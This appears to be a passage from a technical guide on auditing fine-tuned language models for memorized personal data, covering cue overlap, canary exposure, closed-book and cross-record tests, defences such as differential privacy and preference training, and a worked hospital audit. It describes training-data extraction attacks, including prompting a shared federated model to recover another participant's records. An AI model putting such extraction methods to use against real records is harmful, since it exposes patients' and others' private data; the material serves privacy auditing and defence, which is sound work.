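Matched controls show how often a model is right without having trained on a record, but not how it gets the answer. Often the prompt contains most of the answer. Suppose a letterhead lists the fax number +49 89 3563 2786 just before the telephone number +49 89 3563 2785. The model can copy all the digits but the last and guess that one, and it will be right at least one time in ten. An email address that follows its owner's name is often just as easy to guess. The direct extraction test counts correct answers of both kinds as hits.

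Repeating the query in an unrelated context, as Maricato did with documents from the Pile, doesn't catch hits where the prompt supplied the answer. The unrelated context lacks the name or fax number, so the model fails there, and the hit is wrongly counted as a leak from the document.

### Measuring the overlap

Luo and colleagues measure how much of the answer the prompt gives away. *Cue overlap* is the share of the target data that can already be read from the prompt:

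$$c(s,p)=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(\nu(s),\nu(p))}{|\nu(s)|}$$

Here *s* is the target data and *p* is the prompt. The function *ν* lowercases text and removes everything except letters and digits. LCS is the length of the longest unbroken string of characters that occurs in both. An overlap of 1 means the prompt contains the full target.

For an email address, Luo and colleagues compute the overlap separately for the part before the @ sign and for the domain, leave out the ending (such as ".de"), and average the two parts in proportion to their length. Take the prompt "Please write to Klaus Albrecht at Isar Hospital, email:" and the target k.albrecht@isarklinik.de:

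- "kalbrecht" has 9 characters, and the longest stretch of it in the prompt is "albrecht", with 8.
- "isarklinik" has 10 characters, and the longest stretch of it in the prompt is "isar", with 4.

The overlap is (8 + 4) / (9 + 10) = 0.63. For phone numbers, only the digits count. The telephone number above has 12 digits, and the fax number supplies the first 11, so its overlap is 0.92.

The measure can be too low. If the address were albrecht.klaus@isarklinik.de, the longest shared stretch before the @ sign would still be "albrecht", 8 letters out of 13, although the prompt contains both names. The measure can also be too high, especially for short targets. The German word "aber" ("but") shares three letters with "Weber", which gives an overlap of 0.6 by coincidence. Luo and colleagues used the measure only for email addresses and phone numbers. For surnames, searching the prompt for the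 whole name is better.

### Email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages

Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models trained on mC4, a public collection of web pages, so they could look up what was in the training data. From pages in 32 languages, they collected nearly 49,000 sets of a name, an email address and a phone number that belonged together. They prompted each model with the 100 tokens before the email address or phone number and generated 15 tokens with greedy decoding.

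| Model | Data | Hits | Hit rate | Mean overlap of hits | Mean overlap of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT3, 13B | Email | 527 | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| mGPT3, 13B | Phone | 118 | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| mGPT3, 1.3B | Email | 364 | 0.75% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| mGPT3, 1.3B | Phone | 91 | 0.19% | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| mGPT2, 560M | Email | 111 | 0.23% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| mGPT2, 560M | Phone | 17 | 0.03% | 0.89 | 0.18 |

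When Luo and colleagues kept only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the hit rate for email addresses fell to nearly zero. For phone numbers, nearly all the hits came from prompts that contained most of the digits. Among these hits, they found many fax numbers and extensions that differed from the target by one or two digits. Half of the largest model's phone hits (59) were in French, where the pages contained many such near-duplicates.

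A few hits don't fit this pattern. The largest model's only hit on a Belarusian email address had an overlap of zero, and its only hit on an English phone number had an overlap of 0.20. These are better candidates for memorization than the other hits, unless they are hotline numbers or addresses that appear on many websites.

The high overlap of the hits doesn't prove that the model was guessing, because a model may need a strong cue to produce an address it has memorized. Luo and colleagues got more convincing evidence from a second experiment, in which they ran the same tests on another 16,826 samples whose email addresses were not in the training set. At every level of overlap, the hit rate was almost the same as for the training samples, so having trained on an address made little difference.

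The probability the model assigned to the correct answer also rose with the overlap, equally for seen and unseen samples. Scoring probabilities instead of hits therefore doesn't remove the problem.

Luo and colleagues also tried prompts that contained a name but no text from the page. About 80% of the email addresses the models got right ended in a common public domain, mostly gmail.com, and the part before the @ sign was nearly always the person's name. The few phone numbers the models got right in this test were all Russian, and in each case the prompt included an email address that contained the number's digits.

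The evidence is less one-sided for the Enron emails. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, reproduced 333 addresses from them, with a mean overlap of 0.77 for hits and 0.55 for misses. Luo and colleagues again attribute the hits to names of people and companies in the prompt, but they give no figures for unseen Enron-style addresses. Huang and colleagues tested related models on addresses outside the training data and found that they did far worse, so some of the hits may reflect real memorization.

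### What an overlap filter throws away

Prompts with high overlap can still provide evidence of memorization, so it is better to compare them with controls of equal overlap than to drop them. Suppose that 1,000 training prompts with an overlap above 0.8 give 300 hits, and 1,000 unseen prompts with the same overlap give 220. The 80 extra hits suggest memorization, but a filter that drops every prompt above 0.5 would delete all 300. Luo and colleagues are therefore too strict when they call low overlap a necessary condition for a valid claim of memorization.

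Nor does low overlap establish memorization, since a common surname like Weber may still be a guess.

The results also come from models that had memorized little personal data. The largest one reproduced about 1% of the email addresses, far less than the Pythia model half its size that Subramani and colleagues tested, though with different data. The mGPT models use older designs, and none has more than 13 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues studied only pre-training. Their method also works for fine-tuning, but the near-zero rates are weak evidence about a recent model fine-tuned on a hospital's letters for ten passes.

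### Secrets that the model can copy

Researchers can sort prompts by cue overlap after training. Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI instead used canaries to control what the model could copy *during* training. In one experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions by topic. They mixed 64 canaries, each with an invented customer name and a four-digit reference code, into the 10,003 training examples. The model had to answer with the topic, the name and the code. The customer's message showed the code in one version of the training data and "[redacted]" in the other.

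After training, they hid the code from the prompt and measured how highly the model still ranked it. If *r* is the rank of the true code among the candidates in a set 𝒴, its *exposure* is

$$\text{exposure}(r)=\log_2|\mathcal{Y}|-\log_2 r$$

There are 10,000 four-digit codes. A code that ranks 100th has an exposure of log₂(10,000/100) = 6.64, and one that ranks first has the maximum, 13.29. Each extra point of exposure halves the rank. A model with no information about the codes ranks the true code in the top half about half the time, so the median exposure should be about 1. The median was 0.98 when the training data contained no canaries.

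When the code was visible in the training input, the median exposure was 0.99 after four appearances of each canary and 1.18 after 64, barely above chance. When the code was hidden from the input, the median exposure was 3.95 after four appearances and 8.90 after eight, and it reached the maximum by 16. The contrast was even starker for Qwen3-14B fine-tuned on questions about financial tables, where visible codes had a median exposure of 0.87 after 512 appearances and hidden codes reached the maximum by 32.

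The loss explains the difference. When the code isn't in the input, a model that guesses gives each digit a probability of about 1/10, so the four digits together add −ln(1/10,000) = 9.2 to the loss. Nothing in the input determines the code, so training can lower this loss only by teaching the model to associate the code with the customer's name and question. When the input includes the code, the model can copy it. If it gives each correct digit a probability of 0.999, the four digits add only 0.004 to the loss, which leaves almost nothing for training to reduce. In a related experiment, two Qwen3 models already copied all 256 test codes correctly before fine-tuning.

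Exposure requires a list of candidates, which is a drawback for real records. Four-digit codes can all be listed, but nobody has a complete list of possible patient names. *TRAP* instead ranks each real value among up to 63 others of the same type from the same collection, so the maximum exposure is log₂ 64 = 6. A patient's name with an exposure of 6 ranks first, whereas a four-digit code with an exposure of 6.64 ranks only 100th, so the two exposures aren't comparable. A first rank also doesn't guarantee that greedy decoding will produce the code, so Schwarzschild and colleagues report the rank and the greedy decoding result separately.

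### Visible, hidden and replaced

The codes that appeared 64 times in the visible version would have looked like a complete leak in an ordinary test. Given a training prompt with the code in it, the model wrote the correct code for every canary. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore recommend running each test three ways, with the rest of the prompt unchanged:

| Prompt | Output of a model that copies | Output of a model that has memorized the code |
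|---|---|---|
| Original code visible | original code | original code |
| Code hidden | a guess | original code |
| Code replaced by another | the new code | original code or the new one |

A correct answer when the code is visible doesn't show whether the model memorized it. A model that outputs the replacement code is following the prompt, but it may also have memorized the original. Hiding the code is the most informative of the three conditions. The GPT-OSS model trained with visible codes copied every replacement and recovered no codes when they were hidden.

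In one case, even hiding the code can give a misleading result. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on inputs that showed each code only as a binary number, with the ordinary digits as the target. After 64 appearances, the models recovered all 64 codes with the binary number and none without it. They had mostly learned which code went with which binary number, although the result looks as if they had learned to convert binary numbers. When the researchers showed them 256 new binary numbers, they converted none correctly, though they usually got the first digit right.

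A model trained on hospital letters might produce a patient's name only when the prompt includes the case number. A tester who removes the number would then miss real memorization. Measuring cue overlap doesn't help, because a case number and a name have no characters in common. The tester should also try case numbers that were never in the training data. If the model names the right patient for case numbers from the training data but does no better than guessing for new ones, it has memorized the pairs.

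If the patient's name appears earlier in the prefix when running the three-way check on a discharge letter, the tester can replace it with another patient's name or hide it. Writing "[redacted]" in its place is risky with a model like that of Szep and colleagues, which had learned to write placeholders from its masked targets. A placeholder in the prompt could lead the model to output another placeholder instead of a name it had memorized. Deleting the sentence that contains the name or writing "the patient" avoids this.

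### Dose, timing and other canaries

How often a canary appears is only one of the things that determine its exposure. Schwarzschild and colleagues gave each canary in the banking data eight appearances and varied when they came:

| Appearances fall in | Constant learning rate | Falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

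The *learning rate* sets how far each training step moves the parameters. When the rate is constant, canaries seen later in training leave a stronger trace, perhaps because less training follows that could overwrite them. If the rate falls towards zero by the end, as in many training runs, the last steps barely change the model and late canaries leave almost no trace. The two settings also started from different learning rates, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule. But if a hospital trained a model on its letters once, in date order, it might find quite different exposures for old and recent patients, even if their names were equally distinctive.

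The spacing between repetitions also matters. In a vision-language model that saw each canary only twice, exposure was higher when the two appearances were 125 training steps apart than when they were 16 steps apart.

A canary's exposure depends on how often the other canaries appear. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.95 when all the others also appeared four times, and reached the maximum of 13.29 when the others appeared up to 64 times. The second run contained 1,856 canary examples and the first 256, so the larger total could explain the difference.

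In another experiment, which kept the quantity fixed, Schwarzschild and colleagues placed 64 canaries late in the training of Qwen3-4B and added a second group of 64 either shortly before or shortly after the first. When the second group came before the first, exposure rose for 86% of the canaries in the first group, and the median increase was 4.77. They don't know why. The model may have learned the format of the canaries from the second group, but 512 different canaries that appeared once each had no such effect in a single trial run.

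Low exposure in a handful of canaries therefore gives a hospital only weak reassurance. Their exposure might have been far higher in a different place or with more canaries around them, and the real letters differ from canaries in both respects. Schwarzschild and colleagues make no claim about absolute risk, and note that other prompts might recover codes that theirs did not.

### Names that appear only in the input

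It is tempting to apply the canary results directly to the discharge letters. The patient's name is visible in the input there, and visible codes were practically safe. But the two studies put their secrets in different places:

| | Secret in the training input | Secret in the training target |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries, code visible | yes | yes |
| Canaries, code hidden | no | yes |
| Discharge letters | yes | no |

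In every version of the canary experiment, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained the model to write the code and tested whether it could still write the code when the prompt didn't contain it. Szep and colleagues instead masked the names in the follow-up plans, so the task never required the model to write a name.

The conclusions we can draw depend on whether the loss covered the letters themselves, which is unknown. If it covered only the follow-up plans, we would expect even less memorization than with visible codes, though the canary study didn't test this. A tester who cuts the letter off in the middle would also be asking such a model to continue a kind of text it was never trained to write.

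If the training loss also covered the letters, the first mention of a name resembles a hidden code. The text before it doesn't contain "Albrecht", so the model can lower its loss only by tying the name to the dates and the diagnosis around it. When the name appears again, the model can copy it. For a hospital that trained this way, the hidden-code results are the closer comparison for the first mention, and the visible-code results are no reason to think that mention is safe.

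Repetition doesn't clearly separate the two studies. Szep and colleagues trained for 10 to 25 passes over the data, depending on the dataset, so each letter may have come up about as often as the hidden codes that reached maximum exposure. Yet the fine-tuned models produced very few names in the direct extraction test. The training loss may have excluded the letters, or the names may have become more probable without becoming the most probable output. Szep and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters, which may have limited memorization. Their published results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

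A tester should therefore count first mentions and later mentions separately. Hits on first mentions can't come from copying the same name out of the letter, but hits on later mentions may all come from copying.

### Closed-book tests

*TRAP* hides the answer by removing the whole document that contains it. One of its datasets consists of invented job applicants, each with a dossier of several hundred words that includes an email address, a phone number and a home address. The model learns to extract these details from the dossier, with the training loss computed only on the answer. In the *closed-book* test, the researchers remove the dossier and leave only the instruction, the applicant's name and an application number, so the model has to recall the phone number or guess it.

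In a medical version, *TRAP* uses real published case reports and adds an invented patient identifier, such as ZYRA-4927, to each one. The model learns to give the diagnosis from the case report, and in the closed-book test it sees only the identifier. Because some diagnoses are common enough to guess, *TRAP* compares the model's scores for the training diagnoses with its scores for 897 diagnoses from cases it never saw.

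The job applicant experiments also test the copying explanation independently. In one series, the model had to produce a "portal number" that was not in the dossier but followed from details in it by an unstated rule. The model learned the rule within a few passes over the data when it was a small lookup table, and memorized almost nothing. It never learned a second rule, a weighted sum with a remainder. After 150 passes on data using that second rule, models with 160 million and one billion parameters reproduced the exact number for 15 to 20% of the training applicants when given only the name and application number. They reproduced none for applicants outside the training set, which practically rules out guessing.

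These reproductions appeared only in models whose training continued long after their performance on new data stopped improving. The study's memorization scores for visible contact details also rose with the learning rate. Having the answer in the input therefore reduces the pressure on a model to memorize it, but the model may still do so.

A closed-book prompt looks very different from the prompts the model was trained on, so the model may fail only because it needed more of the original context. The closed-book prompt also tests a narrower threat than the direct extraction test, namely an outsider who knows a name or number but has none of the record.

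For text without a separate question and answer, *TRAP* uses a gentler method that suits the direct extraction test better. It fine-tuned models on student essays with labelled names, email addresses and phone numbers. When one of these occurs more than once in an essay, the prompt for a later occurrence starts right after the previous one. If a discharge letter mentions Mr Albrecht in its first line and again 30 tokens later, the tester would use only the text between the two mentions as the prompt, so the model can't copy the name from it.

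This shortens the prompt, sometimes to a few words, so a low hit rate could come from the missing context as well as the missing name. The tester can separate these two effects by keeping the full 50 tokens and replacing the earlier "Albrecht" with another surname. If the model still writes "Albrecht", it didn't copy the name from the prompt.

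## Reading the two results together

After running both tests and their controls, a tester has two numbers for hits beyond guessing, one direct and one cross-record. Together they narrow down where a leak comes from. Below, "high" means clearly above the controls, whatever the raw count.

### Four patterns

| Direct hits | Cross-record hits | Likely source | Rival explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
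| High | High | Repeated boilerplate, such as signatures | Links to individual patients, plus a learned stock of names | Count staff and patients separately; run held-out letters with the same signatories |
| High | Few | A link between context and person | The prompt supplied the answer | Hide or replace the cue; compare with held-out prompts of equal overlap |
| Low | High | A learned stock of names | A badly matched control list, or a few names repeated many times | List the most frequent names; compare each with equally common control names |
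| Low | Low | Nothing this test can detect | The model has memorized names but writes placeholders or likelier names | Compare the probability of the right name in training and held-out letters |

Signatures can raise both counts. If a head of department signed 400 of 1,000 letters and the model ends every letter with his name, the result is 400 direct hits and 600 cross-record hits, all from one name. The model that Szep and colleagues trained with regularization seems to follow much the same pattern. Its 2,006 direct hits came from only 17 names, and it had another 3,382 cross-record hits, compared with 1,939 for the base model. Held-out letters are a good check because the same man signs them, and the model gets those right too, whereas a link between one patient and one letter can't help it with a letter it has never seen. Subtracting the held-out score therefore removes the hits that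 come from signatures, but subtracting the base model's score doesn't.

A model with many direct hits and few cross-record hits writes "Albrecht" in Albrecht's letter and mostly placeholders or strangers' names in other letters. None of the models that Szep and colleagues tested on the discharge letters shows this pattern. The models in *TRAP* that recalled portal numbers only for training applicants come closest to it.

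The opposite pattern suggests that the model has learned which names occur in the files but not where they belong. This may be true of Llama 3.2 3B, though it may also just write more names than its base model. Llama 3.1 8B fits the other explanation better because it repeats a few names many times.

Shuffling the saved outputs can show whether a model has linked names to their context or has only learned a stock of names, without generating new outputs. The tester reassigns the outputs to the prompts at random, so that nearly every name is paired with the wrong letter, and counts the direct hits again. Most of the hits disappear if the model had linked names to letters, but the count barely changes if it had only a stock of names. The tester needs to shuffle signatures separately, because a model that knows only who signs letters would otherwise lose hits as well.

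### Who could use a hit

An attacker targeting a particular person needs that person's data, so only a direct hit helps him. For example, a hospital might give researchers letters with the names blacked out, and one researcher might want to know whose letter he has. Szep and colleagues assume roughly this kind of attacker, who has part of the training set, perhaps in anonymised form. A cross-record hit misleads him, and he may attribute Albrecht's torn meniscus to Mr Weber, whose knees are healthy.

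An untargeted attacker, who wants to blackmail patients or sell a list of them, can use any real name, whichever letter produced it. The cross-memorization count is therefore the better measure of harm for this attacker, and the unique count is better than the total. But without an inventory, the attacker has no obvious way to tell real patients' names from made-up ones.

How much a single cross-record hit discloses depends on whether the model would have written the name anyway:

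$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{name in output}\mid\text{person in the records})}{\Pr(\text{name in output}\mid\text{person not in the records})}$$

The odds here refer to whether a particular person was a patient. For Weber the fraction is close to 1, because the model writes "Weber" whether or not a particular Mr Weber was in the files. Even if the name came from a letter, it would not identify a particular person, because thousands of people share it.

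A surname that only one person in Munich has is different. Suppose there is a 1% chance that he was a patient, and the model writes his name in 5% of test runs if he was and in 0.05% if he wasn't. The fraction is then 100, and seeing the name once raises the chance that he was a patient from 1% to about 50%. If the model was trained only on letters about bone tumours, this comes close to revealing a diagnosis.

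The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, draws similar distinctions in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). It says that membership of a dataset can itself reveal something about a person, for example when the data comes from a rowing club, but that conclusions anyone could draw from the general population don't make a dataset personal. When nobody can trace how an inference was made, the EDPB suggests comparing the results with and without the person's record, which serves as a control for that individual. In another example, someone infers the salaries of a company's staff and gets one employee's right but can't tell which, and the EDPB does not count this as a failure of anonymity.

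### Where the names come from

Stout (2026), in the policy brief *LLMs Are Not Databases*, calls repetition the most reliable indicator of memorization, but frequency explained less than a quarter of the variation in the regression by Szep and colleagues (R² = 0.237, from a single training run). Szep and colleagues describe the relationship as very weak, although that R² corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49, which most people would call moderate. They suspect that a name's context and its usefulness for the task matter more than its frequency, but they did not test this directly.

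The two claims may also concern different kinds of repetition. In *Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) planted canaries in 5,000 synthetic medical records. Each canary contained an invented drug name, and they inserted whole records 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 times. More copies generally made the drug name easier for the model to predict. In the Munich letters, a surname that occurs 200 times may belong to 50 different patients with different complaints. The model then gets many examples of the name but few that link it to any one context.

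Other people's records also affect what a model reproduces about a person. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia articles with Enron email addresses inserted once each, saving the model after every tenth of training. Some addresses that could not be extracted soon after the model had seen them could be extracted later, after it had trained on other people's addresses. These cases made up as much as a third of the memorization. The researchers then deleted later training text that contained the names from such addresses, and retrained. After this, all but 10 of 177 addresses could no longer be extracted, so training on text about one person can apparently make the address of someone with the same name extractable.

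Adding some people's data raised the extraction of other people's by up to about 7.5 times, and removing some people's data exposed other people's. Borkar and colleagues had checked that the base models did not already produce the email addresses. A fine-tuned model could still have assembled some of them from a first name, a surname and a familiar domain, since the overlapping text would supply the parts. Either way, a hospital that deletes one patient's letters and retrains has to test again whether any remaining patient's data can be extracted.

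Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, looked for leaks between institutions in *federated fine-tuning*, where several organisations train a shared model by exchanging parameter updates but not their records. They simulated five participants with Chinese legal texts. One participant, the attacker, prompted the shared model with the words that preceded personal data in its own files, and counted the outputs that began with data found only in another participant's files. This cross-memorization test has no direct extraction counterpart, because the right answer to each prompt is already in the attacker's own files.

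The attacker sampled 15 continuations for each of 71,006 prefixes and recovered between 20% and 31% of the victim's 8,870 items, depending on the model. With about three million prefixes and extra fine-tuning on the attacker's own data, the highest recovery rate was 56.6%. Names, addresses and birthdays were the most exposed.

The controls make these figures look much less alarming. Baichuan2-7B produced 2,568 of the victim's items after federated fine-tuning and 2,566 before it. It gained 407 items and lost 405, so the new items, which Hu and colleagues cite as evidence of memorization, may only reflect a change in which items the model happened to guess. Qwen1-8B showed a clearer gain. With the large set of prefixes, it produced 554 items only after fine-tuning and 308 only before, while 4,611 appeared both times.

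Hu and colleagues also replaced all the labelled personal data in the training texts with asterisks and trained again. The number of items recovered from Qwen1-8B fell only from 2,034 to 2,017. They attributed this to labels they had missed and to court documents in the model's pre-training data. Chance is another explanation, because a million samples will include many real birthdays. One participant's prompts can clearly extract data that another participant holds, but most of that data could be extracted without the shared training.

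### Defences that move the two counts apart

Szep and colleagues tested several ways of reducing leakage, and their results show that a defence can lower one count while raising the other. Apart from regularization, they tried these three:

- *Differential privacy* limits how far any one training record can move the model's parameters and adds random noise to every update.
- *Unlearning*, here with a method called UnDial, takes the fine-tuned model and trains it to give chosen names a lower probability. For the discharge letters they chose 6,000 names, none of which were among the names they later tested.
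- *Preference training*, here with direct preference optimization (DPO), shows the fine-tuned model pairs of continuations and rewards it for preferring the one with placeholders to the one with personal data.

The table gives total hits on names in the discharge letters, with the number of different names in parentheses. The task score measures how closely the model's follow-up plans resemble the real ones.

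| Model | Task score | True prefix, direct | True prefix, cross-memorization | Enhanced prefix, direct | Enhanced prefix, cross-memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.2 1B** | | | | | |
| Base model | 0.52 | 1 (1) | 1,940 (719) | 25 (15) | 9,638 (3,974) |
| Fine-tuned | 0.71 | 1 (1) | 1,604 (1,334) | 91 (15) | 11,754 (4,453) |
| Differential privacy | 0.70 | 0 (0) | 161 (154) | 30 (11) | 5,624 (1,589) |
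| Unlearning | 0.67 | 1 (1) | 1,587 (1,103) | 31 (13) | 9,456 (3,593) |
| Preference training | 0.71 | 1 (1) | 1,163 (1,009) | 31 (13) | 6,298 (2,860) |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | | |
| Base model | 0.40 | 13 (13) | 1,781 (1,002) | 83 (41) | 8,379 (4,083) |
| Fine-tuned | 0.74 | 8 (7) | 5,469 (310) | 48 (29) | 7,564 (1,281) |
| Differential privacy | 0.72 | 13 (12) | 1,177 (558) | 50 (29) | 6,594 (2,135) |
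| Unlearning | 0.64 | 11 (11) | 1,195 (861) | 51 (22) | 11,215 (2,295) |
| Preference training | 0.70 | 0 (0) | 18 (18) | 3 (3) | 43 (42) |

With the true prefix, the 8B model had more direct hits under differential privacy than under plain fine-tuning (13 instead of 8), but far fewer hits in the cross-memorization test (1,177 instead of 5,469). A tester who ran only the cross-memorization test would conclude that the defence worked very well, although the direct test shows no benefit. The number of different names rose from 310 to 558, still well below the base model's 1,002, so the defence may have done little more than stop the model from repeating a few names. Unlearning had much the same effect with the true prefix, but with the enhanced prefix it raised the cross-memorization count from 7,564 to 11,215.

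Preference training reduced both counts to nearly zero in the 8B model. The 18 remaining hits are far below the 1,781 that the base model got by guessing. A model that had merely forgotten the letters would still guess common surnames, so this one has stopped writing names in these places. The two counts are not enough to tell whether it has also forgotten the names.

Szep and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds only for the 1B model, three times with differential privacy and five times with each of the other methods:

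| Llama 3.2 1B | True prefix, cross-memorization | Enhanced prefix, direct | Enhanced prefix, cross-memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1,940 | 25 | 9,638 |
| Fine-tuned | 1,562 ± 1,073 | 45.6 ± 25.6 | 9,835 ± 2,813 |
| Differential privacy | 327 ± 149 | 27.3 ± 5.5 | 7,013 ± 2,670 |
| Unlearning | 1,631 ± 656 | 29.0 ± 4.4 | 10,066 ± 2,248 |
| Preference training | 1,343 ± 1,118 | 31.0 ± 5.9 | 6,930 ± 2,673 |

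Differential privacy has the lowest average number of hits with the true prefix, but with one seed it gave 450 hits, compared with 376 for plain fine-tuning. Preference training had a more consistent effect than its averages show. It lowered the cross-memorization count for all five seeds with both kinds of prefix, by an average of 14% with the true prefix and 30% with the enhanced one. The 8B model has only one run per method, so a change from 8 direct hits to 13 could easily be noise.

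The base model gets 25 direct hits without any training on the letters, and no defence against memorization can be expected to remove those. Plain fine-tuning gets 45.6 hits, which is 20.6 above the base model's score. Differential privacy lowers the total to 27.3, removing 18.3 of those 20.6 hits, or 89%. Szep and colleagues conclude that even the best methods cut direct memorization by only about 40% because they compare the 27.3 hits with all 45.6.

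Changing the decoding rule can reverse the ranking of methods. The 1B model with differential privacy had no direct hits under greedy decoding, but when Szep and colleagues sampled 32 continuations for each true prefix, it had 91, compared with 71 after plain fine-tuning. Unlearning and preference training brought the sampled hits down to 43 and 42. When preference training was added to differential privacy, the cross-memorization count stayed low, at 155, but the sampled direct hits rose to 107.

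On the synthetic financial documents, differential privacy at the same setting barely reduced direct hits, from 3,601 to 3,563. Preference training cut them to 2,616, below the base model's 3,402. For unlearning, Szep and colleagues report 2,717 hits in their main results but 4,031 in a breakdown by type of data, and they don't explain the difference.

### Why differential privacy doesn't cover repeated facts

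The guarantee behind differential privacy compares two training sets, *D* and *D*′, that differ in a single record. For any set *S* of models that the training procedure *M* might produce,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller *ε* means that one record can change the result less, and *δ* is a small allowance for failure. The results above use *ε* = 6 and *δ* = 0.00001. Since *e*⁶ is about 403, a name that would appear 0.1% of the time without Albrecht's letter could appear as much as 40% of the time with it. Actual training usually stays far below this limit.

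If Albrecht has two letters in the training set, the guarantee for both together has twice the *ε*. The factor becomes *e*¹², or about 163,000, which puts the limit on his name's probability above 100%, so the limit has no effect. The hospital could fix this by treating all of a patient's letters as one record, but the data that Szep and colleagues used was not grouped by patient. Even grouping by patient would not protect a surgeon whose name appears in 800 patients' letters. Szep and colleagues, following Lukas and colleagues, write that differential privacy hides who contributed the data, not whom the data is about.

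A missing guarantee doesn't necessarily mean a leak. Zhao and colleagues trained with differential privacy at *ε* = 8, and their canaries stayed hard to predict even after 64 copies, though the model also learned less about medicine. They used a single seed and tested 20 canaries at each number of copies.

A stricter guarantee also doesn't always lower the counts. At *ε* = 2, Szep and colleagues' 1B model had 17,405 hits in the cross-memorization test with the enhanced prefix, three times as many as at *ε* = 6 and more than after plain fine-tuning. A stronger limit on what the model learns from each letter should not make it memorize more, so most of those hits are probably guesses.

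### An invented audit from start to finish

A hospital has 10,000 discharge letters, each about a different patient. It holds out 2,000 at random and fine-tunes a model on the other 8,000, with a loss that covers the whole letter. It would like to give the model to a partner clinic. The tester cuts each training letter twice, before the first labelled mention of the patient's surname and before the signature, and uses greedy decoding:

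| Prompts | Direct test | Cross-memorization test |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 2,400 (14) | 7,200 (22) |
| Patients | 96 (88) | 1,540 (610) |

The signatures come first because they account for most of the hits. The model names the right doctor in 30% of the training letters and in the same share of the held-out letters. The signatures are boilerplate, and all 22 doctors are listed on the hospital's website, so the tester reports the signature hits separately.

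For the patients, the tester searches the prompts and finds 400 training letters whose letterhead already contains the surname, which the labelling had missed. The tester drops these and the 100 held-out letters with the same problem, leaving 7,600 training letters with 76 direct hits and 1,400 cross-record hits.

In the 1,900 remaining held-out letters, the model gets 4 surnames right. At that rate, guessing would produce 16 direct hits in the training letters, so about 60 of the 76 hits there are unexplained. If training on a letter made no difference, a fifth of the 80 hits should be in the held-out letters, and 4 or fewer would land there only about once in 7,000 audits. Two more training runs with new seeds give 61 and 83 hits in the training letters, and 3 and 5 in the held-out ones.

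The fine-tuned model had more cross-record hits than the base model (1,400 against 640) because it wrote surnames more often. It wrote a surname in 4,700 outputs and the base model in 2,100, so about 30% of the names were on the list in both cases. For a stricter control, the tester draws 1,000 random lists of 2,000 training patients and counts the cross-record hits for each. The counts range from 820 to 960, and the list of the 2,000 held-out patients gives 890, so the model does not write training patients' names more often than held-out patients' names.

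The model could still have leaked a few rare names. Nine surnames, each belonging to only one patient, appear in other people's letters, and all nine patients are in the training set. With four training patients for every held-out patient, this would happen by chance 13% of the time (0.8⁹). Nine names are too few to distinguish leakage from chance, so the tester lists them as unresolved.

High direct hits with no excess of cross-record hits suggest that the model has linked some patients to their letters. The model gets only 76 of the 4,700 surnames right (1.6%), but its probabilities show which guesses are most likely to be correct. It gives 52 of its guesses a probability above 90%, and 44 of those are right. No surname in the held-out letters gets such a high probability. An outsider who had the letters without the names, and could read the model's probabilities, could therefore name 44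 patients correctly and be wrong about only 8. The tester concludes that the model leaks patients' names and that the hospital should not hand it over. If the hospital retrains with a defence, it should repeat the audit with the same prompts and held-out letters.

The hospital also could not call this model anonymous by the EDPB's standard. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB requires that the likelihood of extracting personal data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, be insignificant for every person in the training data, given all the means reasonably likely to be used. A leak rate of 0.8% therefore does not meet the standard if 44 patients are at real risk. Hiding the probabilities behind an interface would not be enough either, because the assessment must also consider direct access to the model. Two low counts would have supported the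 hospital's case but not proved it, since the EDPB accepts a passed test only as evidence of resistance to the attacks tested. It also expects records of who tested the model, how, and with what results. The opinion relies on guidance from 2014 that the draft guidelines of July 2026 will replace once they are final, as the law firm Sidley notes in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft still requires the risk to be insignificant for every individual, but whether the data is anonymous can depend on who holds it. The underlying definition of personal data may not change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported in October 2026 that EU governments want to keep it in the coming negotiations over the General Data Protection Regulation.

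## What token-level tests under ordinary inference miss

The hypothetical audit found a leak, but a test that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because a model can memorize a patient's name without printing it during the test. The tester may also have checked too few outputs or searched them for the wrong thing.

### Why zero hits are weak evidence

Suppose the model gives "Albrecht" a probability of 1% after his true prefix, and greedy decoding produces a more likely name. With sampling, the chance of seeing Albrecht at least once in *n* samples is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This chance is only about 27% with 32 samples, and reaching 90% takes 230 samples. If 32 samples don't contain the name, the tester can rule out (at 95% confidence) only probabilities above about 9%.

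Small probabilities add up across a hospital's patients. If 8,000 patients' names each had a probability of 1%, greedy decoding might produce none of them, while sampling once per letter would produce about 80.

In Szep and colleagues' tests on pathology reports, greedy decoding produced no correct names, but with 32 samples per prefix the fine-tuned model had 63 direct hits and the base model 72. Greedy decoding had therefore missed correct outputs, but these aren't evidence of memorization, since the base model had more of them. On the discharge letters, direct hits under sampling also fell after fine-tuning in all three Llama models, from 82 to 71, 164 to 133 and 478 to 226.

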